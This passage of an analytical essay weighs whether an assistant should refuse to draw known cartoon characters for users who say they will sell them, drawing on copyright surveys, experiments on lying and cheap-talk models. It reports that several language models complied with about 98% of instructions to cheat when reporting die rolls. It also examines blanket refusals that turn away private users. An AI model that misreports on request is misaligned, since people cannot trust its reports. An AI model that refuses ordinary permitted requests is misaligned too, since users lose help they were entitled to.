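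The firm then described particular uses and asked for a rating from 1 (definitely non-commercial) to 100 (definitely commercial).

| Use of the work | Average rating by creators | Average rating by users |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes money | 91.7 | 89.4 |
| It advertises another product | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| It appears on a website whose advertisements only cover hosting costs | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| A school that charges tuition puts it in course materials | 56.3 | 57.4 |
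| The use has a charitable purpose | 34.1 | 45.0 |

Respondents thought private use at home or with friends was the least commercial, which fits the parent's banner in case A. They considered advertising almost as commercial as making money in general, so they would probably call the firm's parody in case D commercial even though nobody pays to hear it. They also gave nearly the same rating to a user who intends to make money from a sale as to one who does, which matters because an assistant can only be told about the intention.

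The ratings also seem to reflect approval and self-interest. When a non-profit used a work for a purpose its creator found objectionable, creators' average rating rose from 34.1 to 43.7 and users' from 45.0 to 59.6, though nobody earned more. People who made money from their own or other people's works generally rated uses as less commercial than everyone else did, except for private use, which they rated as more commercial.

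The survey is old, and only 5–6% of the people the firm invited responded. It also asked what is commercial, not what is wrong, so a respondent could give the T-shirts a score of 100 without objecting to them.

### Payment, credit and permission

Mandel, Fast and Olson (2016), in *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy*, asked more directly about right and wrong in three online studies of American adults. In the first, 50 people gave their opinions about copying someone else's creative work and often worried that the creator would lose credit. In the second, 116 people ranked four possible reasons for intellectual property laws. Preventing plagiarism came first for 37%, while giving creators an incentive, the usual justification for US copyright, came first for 26%. US law has very few rules about credit, so a copier who names the creator can still infringe.

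The third study had 443 participants and tested payment and credit separately. Each participant read three short stories about someone who copied a book, song, painting, medicine, electronic device or computer program. The copier took an idea, some of the expression or the whole work. Half the participants rated whether the law should allow this, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely). They rated the story as told, then again supposing the copier earned nothing, credited the creator, copied for education or had permission.

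| What participants assumed | Idea copied | Expression copied | Whole work copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story as told | 4.63 | 3.40 | 2.93 |
| The copier earns nothing | 5.03 | 4.09 | 3.76 |
| The copier credits the creator | 5.10 | 4.25 | 3.82 |
| The copying is for education | 5.07 | 4.17 | 4.12 |
| The creator gave permission | 5.57 | 5.34 | 5.42 |

Participants rated copying expression about 0.7 points higher on average when the copier earned nothing. The increase was slightly larger when the copier gave credit, and almost two points when the copier had permission. In the stories about copying a whole painting, 37.5% of participants would allow the copying as described, 70% if the copier earned nothing, 72.5% if the copier gave credit and 95% if the copier had permission.

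Payment made less difference when the copier took only an idea, which most participants already accepted. In one such story, which comes close to stylistic imitation, a musician who knew a band's song wrote another in the same key, with a similar rhyming pattern and the same blend of reggae and jazz, but with new words and a new melody. Of the participants who read this story, 65% said the law should allow what the musician did.

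The study probably doesn't measure the full effect of a sale. In one story, a person buys an MP3, adds a short introduction and emails it to several people. If readers already assume that this person earns nothing, telling them so would change little. It would be better to tell one group that the copier sells the song and another that the copier gives it away. Participants also answered all five questions in a row, which may have encouraged them to treat each new fact as important. The percentages for individual stories, such as the one about the painting, come from only a few dozen people each.

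The participants were younger and more liberal than the American public, but *Intuitive intellectual property law* (Fast, Olson and Mandel, 2017) replicated the main findings with a nationally representative sample. The Creative Commons survey also found strong support for credit. Of the users surveyed, 61% said people should always credit the creator, and another 30% said they should when the creator asks or the licence requires it.

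*Remixers’ Understandings of Fair Use Online* (Fiesler and Bruckman, 2014) reports that people who remix existing works believe their work can do "market good" by bringing the original to a wider audience. They also believe that credit is unnecessary when the source is obvious.

The T-shirt seller in case B could use both arguments, since everyone recognises the character and the shirts might remind people of the film. The argument about recognition works well enough for a famous character but badly for a little-known illustrator. The argument about publicity is weaker, because a shirt that advertises the film can still replace a licensed shirt. A participant in a Creative Commons focus group expressed this worry about substitution by saying that "noncommercial is really non-compete".

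### Suspicion of profit

People may dislike commercial copying partly because they distrust profit in general. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) argues that people easily see how profit can encourage companies to harm others but overlook how it can encourage companies to benefit them. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Bhattacharjee worked, participants in the first two studies thought that more profitable industries and large companies did more harm to society. In NextBillion's *People Think Companies Can't Do Good and Make Money*, the researchers add that Americans they surveyed expected harmful business practices to increase profits.

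People became less hostile to profit when the researchers carefully prompted them to think about its long-run incentives, according to a summary reproduced by the Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. Prompting them to think about the short run made no difference. The researchers concluded that, by default, people see profit as zero-sum, so that whatever a company gains, someone else must lose.

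*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reported four experiments in which people judged efforts with both charitable and personal benefits to be worse than similar efforts with no charitable benefit. One experiment, described by TIME, concerned a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace because he hoped to impress her. She worked at a coffee shop in one version and at a homeless shelter in the other. His motive was equally selfish in both, but at the shelter he also helped people in need.

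Newman and Cain link this to a distinction between communal relationships, where people are supposed to care about each other, and market relationships, where they are expected to weigh costs and benefits. The distinction may apply to the fan-fiction writer in case E, who offers her stories as gifts to a community but also links to a donation page. Some readers might therefore think worse of her than of a novelist who openly sells books. This is only a guess, because the experiments were about charity, not copying.

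The effect is also easy to weaken. In another experiment, participants considered a campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits to charity. They rated Gap poorly when reminded that it kept the other half, but more highly when also asked to consider that it didn't have to give anything. Newman said the effect "can be framed away", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*.

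Neither set of findings shows that people are wrong about the T-shirt seller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues defend profit partly by arguing that companies in a competitive market usually make money by giving customers something they value. The seller's customers get shirts they like, but the character's owner may lose sales and receives nothing in return. The belief that one side gains at the other's expense may therefore be partly true of the seller, though it is less likely to be true of the novelist in case C.

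### When the copier uses AI

In early 2025 the auction house Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated art for more than $700,000. More than 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the models on copyrighted pictures without consent. The neuroscientist Ionela Bara mentions the sale in *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, a Scientific American article about three experiments with 100 participants each.

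In the first study, Bara and her colleagues used an image generator to make 40 pictures in the style of the painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants read a short explanation of how such a system learns from a large set of existing art. All participants rated how moral it was to make the pictures with AI, to earn money or prestige from them, and to call them conventional art. Those who had read the explanation found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone gained money and prestige from them, but just as attractive.

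Sorolla died in 1923, so he could not have lost a commission to the pictures. Participants may have been thinking of living artists whose work was in the training data, or objected to people taking credit for a machine's work. The article reports money and acclaim together, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered by itself. In the second experiment, participants who knew how the generator worked did not find pictures more acceptable when the researchers said the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised.

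Mike Schuster and Joseph Avery tested whether people judge copying differently when it is done with AI. They told 397 people about an up-and-coming artist who sued a large brand for copying her work in an advertising campaign. Half heard that the brand had used generative AI, and half that it had hired a human designer. Those told about AI were more likely to say that she should sue and that the brand had infringed her copyright, according to Terry College of Business' *AI art may lead to more lawsuits*. They also awarded her 30% more on average, $7,719 compared with $5,931.

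The advertisements had copied only the artist's style, which copyright does not protect, yet most of the AI group was willing to hold the brand liable. In the study by Mandel and colleagues, which did not involve AI, no story led most participants to want to forbid legal copying. The difference may come from the AI, the size of the brand or the sympathetic young artist. The brand was equally large and commercial in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more lenient towards a fan who made the same picture for fun.

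Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) asked about commercial and non-commercial use separately in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*. They held an online exhibition of AI art with 432 American participants, some of whom made pictures while others only judged them. For each picture, participants chose who should have the right to display it and to make copies, for commercial and for non-commercial purposes. They could choose as many people or organisations as they liked.

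| Who should have the right | Non-commercial use | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| The person who made the picture with AI | More than 60% | More than 60% |
| Artists whose work was in the training data | About 50% | About 50% |
| The company that developed the AI | About 41% | About 33% |
| Anyone | 58% to display, 47% to copy | About 9% |

Commercial purpose made a large difference to what participants would let strangers do, but more than 60% still thought the person who prompted the AI should have commercial rights. Many therefore had no objection to an AI user selling a picture. However, the pictures were portraits, landscapes and abstract images that participants had thought up themselves. If the pictures had shown a famous cartoon character, participants might have given those rights to the character's owner instead of the AI user.

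Entrants in the exhibition also showed some self-interest. The makers of the ten best pictures each won $25, and entrants could affect the result through their ratings. Those who judged both their own and others' entries rated their own about 1.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. They were not more likely to claim rights over their own pictures, perhaps because those rights were hypothetical and the prizes were real. A seller and an illustrator who disagree about what is fair may therefore each be less impartial than they think.

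Buyers seem to care whether the artist gets paid. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, first asked 200 people to choose between T-shirts with AI-generated designs at different prices. The style of Alphonse Mucha, a Czech painter known for his posters, added $7.52 to what a shirt was worth to them, while Frida Kahlo's style reduced it by $2.71.

In a second study, 168 people chose between AI-generated pictures to hang on a wall. They were willing to pay more if the artist received a percentage of each sale, or if the AI had used no particular artist's style. A flat fee for training the AI had no clear effect. When asked directly, 87% agreed that artists should receive fair compensation if AI uses their style. The purchases were imaginary, and people may be less generous with their own money. Still, they preferred that the sale go ahead and the artist get a share.

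### Separating money from everything else

The studies that concern copying or AI art differ in what they tested and what they kept the same.

| Study | Profit | Credit or payment to the creator | Size of the copier | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons | Tested | Not tested | Partly tested | No |
| Mandel and colleagues | Tested | Credit tested | Not tested | No |
| Sorolla experiments | Asked about, along with acclaim | Not tested | Not tested | Always |
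| Schuster and Avery | Always commercial | Not tested | Always a large brand | Tested |
| Lima and colleagues | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Always |
| Wang and colleagues | Always for sale | Payment tested | Not tested | Always |

Participants in the study by Mandel and colleagues gave profit and credit about equal weight, and gave permission much more. The effect of the copier's size is harder to assess. Respondents to the Creative Commons survey rated uses by for-profit companies as more commercial than uses by individuals, but such companies are usually both larger and more interested in money. They also rated a professional's use as much less commercial when it earned no money, which suggests that money mattered more than professional status.

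A direct test would describe the same AI-generated picture of a character to two groups, telling one that it was for a banner and the other that it was for T-shirts. Researchers would also have to keep the number of copies the same, for example by comparing ten shirts sold with ten given away. Otherwise, participants might be objecting to the number of shirts rather than the money. None of these studies makes that comparison.

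### From disapproval to refusal

Even if such a test showed that most people think selling the shirts is unfair, it would not follow that an assistant should refuse to draw the picture.

In most of these studies, participants judged whoever did the copying. They decided whether the brand should pay the artist, not whether the software should have refused to make the advertisements. Someone may disapprove of a neighbour who photocopies a whole novel without wanting photocopiers to check what is being copied. An assistant is more like a hired illustrator than a photocopier, however, and people might expect an illustrator to turn down some jobs. Researchers could ask participants whether an illustrator, an assistant and a print shop should each refuse the same request.

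Participants in the study by Mandel and colleagues were also judging what the law should allow. People might accept a refusal by one company where they would oppose a legal ban, because the user can go elsewhere. But they might just as well object to a private company enforcing a rule that they would accept from a legislature.

If people's sense of fairness justified refusing sellers, it would justify other refusals too, because credit mattered to participants at least as much as payment did. A provider that followed their views would have as much reason to refuse a parent who wants a birthday banner and doesn't plan to credit the character's creator as to refuse a seller who does. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to refuse the parent. The provider would need another reason, such as the risk of lost sales, to act on people's views about payment but not credit.

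### Public legitimacy and bias

There is still a good case for taking public opinion seriously. Lima and colleagues cite theories that a law should reflect ordinary people's intuitions, partly because people are then more willing to obey it. Mandel and colleagues add that copyright increasingly depends on voluntary compliance because technology has made copying so easy. An assistant's rules similarly depend on voluntary compliance. Users who think a refusal is fair may drop the plan or ask for a licence, while those who think it is silly will probably look for another way to get the picture.

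Many of the survey results fit a rule under which the AI helps the parent and refuses the seller. People consider private use at home the least commercial use, and they are more willing to allow copying when nobody earns money from it. If the AI ignored purpose, many of them would probably find a refusal harsh on the parent, and might find help for the seller unfair to the character's creator.

But a provider cannot follow public opinion in every case. In one of Mandel and colleagues' stories, someone painted their own picture of an artist's collage. The researchers considered this illegal, but 85% of participants would have allowed it. A provider that helped with every request like this could expect complaints from artists and possibly lawsuits. If it refused such requests, it would have to explain why public opinion justifies refusing the seller but not helping the painter.

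What platforms have taught people may also partly shape public opinion. According to Georgia Tech (2014), YouTube showed people who had broken its copyright rules a short video in which a cartoon animal tried to push information about fair use off the screen. Fiesler thought the video might suggest that fair use is too difficult for ordinary people. If assistants routinely refused to help sellers, users might believe that selling imitations is always illegal, and a later survey could seem to support the refusals.

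People's views of commercial use may be biased because they dislike profit too readily. They tend to assume profit comes at someone else's expense, and they call a use more commercial when they object to its purpose. They also punish a brand more heavily for using AI even when the legal question is the same. A provider that built these reactions into its assistant would treat some sellers worse than they deserve, including some who don't copy anything that anyone owns.

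Explaining the long-run incentives of profit made people less hostile to companies, while explaining how image generators learn made people more critical of AI art. Both groups had learned something relevant, so these changes don't show that their first reactions were mistaken. Mandel and colleagues found that people who knew more about intellectual property law had much the same opinions about what it should be as people who knew less, so those opinions don't simply come from ignorance of the law.

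People's concern for permission and payment is harder to dismiss as a bias against profit, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a sale. In Wang and colleagues' study, buyers valued a picture more when the artist shared in the proceeds. In Mandel and colleagues' study, 93% of participants would allow someone to copy a whole work with the creator's permission. An assistant that refused everyone who mentioned selling would also refuse sellers who had licensed the work.

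## What a stated purpose is worth when it cannot be checked

When a user asks for a cartoon character, the assistant cannot check what they will do with it. It can usually rely on a user's statement that they will sell it, but a statement that it is just for personal use is much less informative.

If the assistant refuses people who mention selling, almost everyone who mentions it will be planning to sell, because a parent who wants a banner would not get the picture by pretending to run a shop. A claim of private use is less reliable, because anyone who wants the picture has a reason to make that claim, including a seller who knows the assistant would refuse if told the truth.

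Some users who mention a business may never sell anything, such as a student who describes a made-up clothing brand for a class project or a hobbyist who dreams of opening a shop. Many users also don't know that mentioning a business counts against them, so they aren't knowingly giving anything up by doing it. Their remarks are still believable, since few people invent a business when they have nothing to gain from it.

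The admission is still weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the seller may have a licence.

### Cheap talk and pooling

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send and the listener cannot check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when, using the example of Sally, a job applicant. The company has a demanding job and an easy one, and wants to give her the demanding job only if she is able. Only Sally knows how able she is.

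Suppose Sally would be bored in the easy job if she is able and overwhelmed by the demanding one if she isn't. She tells the truth and the company believes her, because a lie would put her in a job she dislikes. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whether or not she is able. She will say she is able in either case, so the company learns nothing from her claim. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, its best choice is then to give her the easy job. An able Sally loses the better job because a less able Sally would have made the same claim.

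This outcome, in which people who differ in the way that matters all send the same message, is called pooling. A parent and a T-shirt seller are like the Sally who wants the demanding job either way, since both want the picture whatever they plan to do with it. In *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk, Wolitzky (2024) gives a speaker who always wants a "yes" as an example of talk that cannot inform the listener.

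In these models the listener decides after hearing the message. A provider instead writes its rule in advance, and Wolitzky notes that a listener who can commit to a rule can often achieve more. Commitment doesn't help much here, though, because users who are willing to lie will make whichever statement gets them the picture.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what happens when a speaker and a listener want similar but not identical things. They found that the speaker reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

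Suppose the assistant gives everyone the picture but adds a warning about licences. Users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (entirely private use) to 1 (entirely commercial use). The assistant tries to match the strength of the warning to the user's position, but each user wants it 0.1 weaker. Users cannot credibly state their exact positions, because they would all understate them slightly.

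Users can still answer truthfully when they have only two rough answers to choose from. Those below 0.7 say "mostly private" and get a warning of strength 0.35, the middle of their range. Those above 0.7 say "mostly commercial" and get 0.85. A user at exactly 0.7 would prefer 0.6, which is equally far from both warnings, and so gains nothing by switching. A user at 0.8 would prefer 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, and so tells the truth. If users wanted the warning to be weaker by 0.25 or more, they would all give the same answer, even with only two to choose from.

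A refusal rules out this kind of compromise. A seller who expects a refusal wants the picture just as the parent does, and no half-true answer is good enough.

Sometimes the purpose is clear from the request itself. The firm in case D, which wants a parody to promote its product, probably wants the product's name in the lyrics, so it could hide its purpose only by giving up part of what it wants. The seller in case B could lie about the purpose and give up nothing, because the picture for the shirt is identical to the one for the banner.

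### One thousand requests

A numerical example shows how lying changes the value of a stated purpose. Its figures are invented to show how the parts of the problem are related, and they don't describe how users behave.

Suppose 1,000 users ask for the same picture of a known character. Of these, 700 want it for private use and 300 plan to sell it. The assistant refuses everyone who states a commercial purpose and helps everyone else. All the private users say the picture is for themselves. A share L of the sellers falsely say the same, and the rest tell the truth.

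The assistant receives 700 true claims of private use and 300L false ones, so the chance that such a claim is false is 300L / (700 + 300L).

| Share of sellers who lie (L) | Claims of private use | Chance that a claim hides a sale | Sellers the assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 17.6% | 150 |
| 0.9 | 970 | 27.8% | 30 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 0 |

The chance of a sale is 30% before a user states any purpose, because 300 of the 1,000 users are sellers. If half the sellers lie, a claim of private use lowers the chance to 17.6%, which is still useful. If nine in ten lie, the claim barely lowers it, and if all of them lie, sellers and private users make the same claim and the chance stays at 30%.

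An admission of selling is reliable however many sellers lie, because no private user in the example claims to be selling. As more sellers lie, the assistant receives fewer admissions. When L is 0.9, it draws the character for the 270 sellers who lie and refuses the 30 who differ from them only in telling the truth.

Sellers can also say nothing about their plans. If the assistant treats silence as private use, the calculation is the same, except that L includes sellers who stay silent about the sale as well as those who lie about it.

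### Adding benefits and harms

To compare this rule with the purpose-blind ones, suppose each private request the assistant helps with is worth +1, each sale it helps with is worth −3, and each refusal is worth 0.

Helping everyone then gives 700 − 900 = −200, and refusing everyone gives 0. Under the purpose-conditional rule, the assistant helps all 700 private users and the 300L sellers who lie, which gives 700 − 900L.

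| Share of sellers who lie (L) | Help everyone | Refuse everyone | Refuse stated sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 0 | 700 |
| 0.5 | −200 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.9 | −200 | 0 | −110 |
| 1 | −200 | 0 | −200 |

The purpose-conditional rule does better than both other rules until L passes about 0.78. One hidden sale cancels the benefit of three private requests, so accepting claims of private use is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in four hides a sale. That share reaches one in four when L is about 0.78, and above that the assistant does better to refuse everyone.

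The rule can be useful even if many sellers lie about their purpose. If half of them deceive the assistant, the rule still stops the other half without burdening any private user.

How much lying the purpose-conditional rule can tolerate depends on the harm from each sale. If each sale were worth −10, the assistant would do better to refuse everyone once L passed about 0.23. If each were worth only −2, helping everyone would give +100, but the purpose-conditional rule would still be the best of the three unless every seller lied.

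### If the truthful sellers are the scrupulous ones

So far the example has treated all sales as equally harmful, but sellers who tell an assistant the truth may also be more careful in other ways. Suppose they would all seek a licence before selling anything, so helping one is worth +1, the same as helping a private user. Sellers who lie would sell without a licence, and helping one is still worth −3.

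If L is 0.5, helping everyone now gives 700 + 150 − 450 = 400. The purpose-conditional rule still gives 250, because the assistant turns away the 150 truthful sellers and helps the 150 who lie. Refusing everyone still gives 0.

Helping everyone gives more value than the purpose-conditional rule at any L, not just 0.5, as long as some sellers tell the truth. This is because the assistant serves the private users and the lying sellers under both rules, but serves the truthful sellers only if it helps everyone. With these values, helping everyone also beats refusing everyone until L passes about 0.83, after which refusing everyone is best, so the purpose-conditional rule is never the best of the three.

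When the assistant helps everyone, sellers have no need to lie, so L is the share of sellers who would lie if they had to.

Some truthful sellers would probably not seek a licence. Suppose each of those sellers would do as much harm as one who lies. The assistant should then refuse truthful sellers unless more than three-quarters of them would seek a licence. If only half would, helping a truthful seller would be worth −1 on average.

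Whether a provider should help everyone or refuse users who say they plan to sell a picture depends more on what those users would do with it than on how many other sellers lie. The provider could learn more by following up with a sample of sellers who mentioned their plans than by trying to catch those who didn't.

### How often people lie when it pays

The closest evidence on how often people would lie about their purpose comes from experiments in which they can lie for money without being caught. Participants toss a coin or roll a die in private, report the result and earn more for some results than for others. The researchers cannot tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how often each result should come up, so they can measure lying across a group.

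*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, whereas people who cared only about money would all have reported the best-paid result. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, honest reports would earn about 50 cents on average, and participants took home 62 cents.

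Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made very little difference to how much people lied. Those who reported many times lied slightly less, which is mildly reassuring for a provider that expects regular users to become more dishonest over time.

Farrell and Rabin noted that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. Complete pooling, in which all users state the same purpose whatever their real one, is therefore best seen as an extreme case. Some sellers will tell the truth even when they know the system will then refuse to make the picture.

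Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why participants hold back from lying. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. In one test, participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid well. The share who lied was almost 30 percentage points higher with the 60% urn, presumably because claiming a good draw then looked less suspicious. Claiming to want a cartoon for private use raises just as little suspicion. If sellers also care about looking honest, more of them will lie about requests that most people make for fun than about requests that nearly always come from businesses.

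In another test, participants lied less when a computer recorded the true result, even though the researchers had made sure nobody would be punished for lying. Users might likewise be less willing to deny having a shop if they know that an assistant remembers last week's conversation about T-shirt prices.

A third test changed what participants expected other people to report, but this had no clear effect on their own honesty. So sellers may not start lying just because they think others do. But they have a reason of their own to lie once they learn that telling the truth gets them refused.

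### Lying to a machine

In most of these experiments, people reported to other people, at least indirectly. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested whether people are less honest with machines. They asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and paid them up to 20 Swiss francs depending on the results they reported.

The researchers varied only how participants made their reports. They estimated lying by comparing the share of reported wins with the 50% that honest reports would produce. For example, if a group reported 62 wins in 100 tosses, it had probably reported 12 of its 50 losses as wins, a cheating rate of 24%.

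| How participants reported | Share of losing tosses they reported as wins |
|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 7.6% |
| Written chat with a person | 11.8% |
| Automated system with a recorded human voice | 20.2% |
| Online form | 23.4% |

The two written methods are the most useful comparison for an assistant that people type to. Participants who typed to a person were about as honest as those who spoke to one, so the lying seems to come from the absence of a person, not the typing. Giving the automated system a human voice made little difference. In an article for the University of Michigan School of Information, Cohn wrote that blatant cheating, which he defined as reporting nine or ten wins, was more than three times as common with a machine as with a person.

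These cheating rates are a rough guide to L, because both measure how often someone who would gain from a lie tells it. If sellers in the example lied at the rate found with the online form, 9% of claims of private use would be false and the purpose-conditional rule would give 489. At the rate for voice calls, 3% would be false and the rule would give 632. Both results are well above 0, the value of refusing everyone. But if the truthful sellers are all scrupulous, helping everyone gives 719 at the online-form rate, so knowing that people are fairly honest isn't enough to tell which rule is best.

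The true figure for an assistant could be higher. A seller's plans are less definite than the result of a coin toss, so they are easier to misreport. A seller can half-believe that a picture is for private use until the shirts are ready. Sellers who are willing to lie may also prefer an assistant to an illustrator, who might ask awkward questions. In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues let people choose between a call and an online form after a first round of coin tosses. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported in the first round.

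Other research suggests that people treat computers less considerately than they treat other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments that found people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present.

But an assistant, unlike an online form, responds to what people say. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than when they were alone, even if it could not intervene. Today's assistants also converse much better than the recorded voice system that the Zurich researchers tested in 2014, but whether that makes people more honest with them is an open question.

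According to Maréchal and colleagues, behaviour in the coin-tossing task also predicts rule-breaking outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misbehaviour at school and watering down milk. A seller who lies to get a picture is therefore probably more likely than a truthful one to ignore the need for a licence.

But three-quarters of truthful sellers would not necessarily get a licence. Some mention their shops only because they have never heard of merchandise licences, and would print the shirts the next day without thinking it was wrong.

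### Saying nothing instead of lying

A seller who doesn't mention their shop may feel more honest than one who denies having it, though the assistant draws the same picture for both. Experiments on delegation suggest that the difference between omitting a fact and denying it matters to people.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to take part in a task with ten die rolls. For each roll, participants earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

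| How participants gave the report or the instruction | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Most participants would not write down a false number, but most were willing to turn the dial towards profit and let the machine work out the rest. A second study, which let 801 people choose whether to delegate, had similar results among those who did.

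If the assistant helps everyone who doesn't mention selling, a seller can get the picture without saying anything false. Under the stricter version of the rule, users would have to state a private purpose, so a seller would have to lie to get it. These results suggest that more sellers would hesitate. In the example, though, the assistant would have to question 700 private users to make 300 sellers uncomfortable about lying.

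The comparison is imperfect because the participants were using a machine to deceive someone else, not deceiving the machine. Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. The participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from the machine than from the human. People in the earlier studies may have been more tempted to cheat because the instructions were vague, not because they were delegating to a machine.

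### Who is to blame for a lie

The calculation leaves out responsibility. If a seller falsely claims private use, the provider can say that it helped in good faith. Most of the blame for any wrongful sale then moves to the seller, who knew the facts and hid them. On this view, asking users about their purpose can be worthwhile even if some of them lie.

Customs officers similarly ask travellers what they are carrying. Honest travellers pay duty and some smugglers get through, but hardly anyone thinks the question is unfair to the honest travellers or that customs should stop asking it.

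Customs officers rely on travellers' declarations, but they also search some suitcases, which gives smugglers a reason to worry and honest travellers some assurance that the rule applies to everyone. An AI assistant can't check a user's stated purpose this way. A seller who lies runs almost no risk from the assistant itself, so the burden of the rule falls almost entirely on people who tell the truth. They might start to feel foolish, as honest travellers might if customs officers never searched anyone.

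A lie also shifts the blame to the user, but the character's owner loses the same sale whether or not the assistant was deceived. A provider may reasonably trust its users when it first introduces the rule. Once it has good evidence that most sellers lie, it can no more treat "this is just for me" as settling the matter than a shop can sell alcohol to anyone who ticks a box to say they are an adult.

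The defence is also stronger morally than legally, since a provider that made the copy itself would be liable even for an innocent infringement.

A provider has some reason to make its help depend on the user's stated purpose rather than help everyone, even when both rules lead to similar sales, because a seller who had to lie cannot say the provider approved of the plan. It is less clear whether this shift of blame is worth turning away truthful sellers who would have got a licence. A provider that values it highly may be giving more weight to staying blameless than to its users' interests.

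### Users who never learn the rule

Many users will never discover that mentioning plans to sell affects what an assistant will generate. They may use it a few times a month, mention their plans in passing and never read a policy. L would then stay low, and the purpose-conditional rule would work well for longer than the theory of cheap talk suggests.

Suppose only one seller in five knows the rule and half of those lie, so that L, the share of sellers who lie, is 0.1. Only about 4% of claims of private use are then false, and under the original values, with every sale worth −3, the rule gives 610.

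When an assistant explains why it will not draw the character, the seller learns which fact to leave out next time. In this version, the assistant refuses 270 truthful sellers. If half of them come back and claim private use, 135 more sales get through. This raises the effective value of L from 0.1 to 0.55, and the rule gives 205 instead of 610.

The assistant could refuse without giving a reason, but that would be unfair to a seller who has a licence and could have said so. It would also teach an unlicensed seller nothing about copyright. Sellers can tell each other which requests were refused, so a provider could not rely on keeping the rule secret for long.

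A seller who makes hundreds of designs will soon notice which requests work, while someone who wants a few shirts for a school fair may not. If the practised sellers also do more harm, a rule based on stated purpose will mainly stop the people who do less.

Suppose 150 practised sellers all lie and each of their sales is worth −5, while 150 casual sellers all tell the truth and each of theirs is worth −1. The average sale is still worth −3 and L is still 0.5, but the purpose-conditional rule now gives 700 − 750 = −50 instead of 250. That is worse than refusing everyone, though better than helping everyone, which gives −200. A provider that counted only refused sellers might think the rule was working, even though the people it had helped were causing most of the harm.

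### When the user admits the plan

It is somewhat uncomfortable to have an assistant ignore a user who says "I will sell these on T-shirts." Even if other sellers can lie, a provider may feel that it cannot disregard what this one has told it.

In the delegation experiments, Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 human agents and paid them to comply. About half of those told outright to cheat as much as possible refused, even though it lost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models are now old, but the gap explains why people might worry about an assistant that never objects.

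The researchers then added warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's message. A provider that wants its assistant to act on admissions would probably also have to specify which admissions matter, rather than rely on a general reminder to be fair.

Providers also have a commercial interest here. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a version the company has since replaced, included protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Even if *Cox* has reduced the legal risk, a provider could still be embarrassed by a published conversation in which its assistant helped a seller who had announced a plan to copy a famous character.

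The comparison with the human agents is limited, however, because they were told to report false numbers, which is dishonest in itself. A user who says "I will sell this" isn't revealing anything dishonest, since they may have a licence or intend to get one. The assistant could also draw the picture and mention that a licence may be needed, instead of refusing or ignoring the remark.

The assistant could ask the seller about a licence, but the answer would usually be cheap talk again. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it, because the listener can check. A licence could be such a fact if the provider could confirm it, but the provider would then be screening users rather than trusting their word.

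An assistant has a much better reason to refuse a seller who says, "I know I need a licence, but I'm not going to get one," than one who only mentions selling, because the first has admitted planning to do something wrong. Scrupulous sellers have no reason to say this, so refusing people who do would turn away very few of them, whereas refusing everyone who mentions selling would penalise honest people who intend to pay for a licence. The narrower refusal might still prevent few sales, since other sellers would soon learn to leave the admission out.

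## How current assistants and platforms treat purpose

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how it wants its models to behave, comes close to the narrower policy of refusing only users who admit to planning something wrong. Under the October 2025 version, a model should refuse a user who reveals an illicit intent, even if it would give the same information to someone else, but a plan to make money does not count as illicit.

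Anthropic took a different approach in September 2026, when its standing instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 ruled out drawings of known characters for everyone, including a parent who wants one for a birthday banner. Companies that sell AI music and pictures distinguish commercial customers from private customers mostly through prices and licences. These govern what a customer may do with the output and usually don't change the output itself.

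### OpenAI's rule on creators

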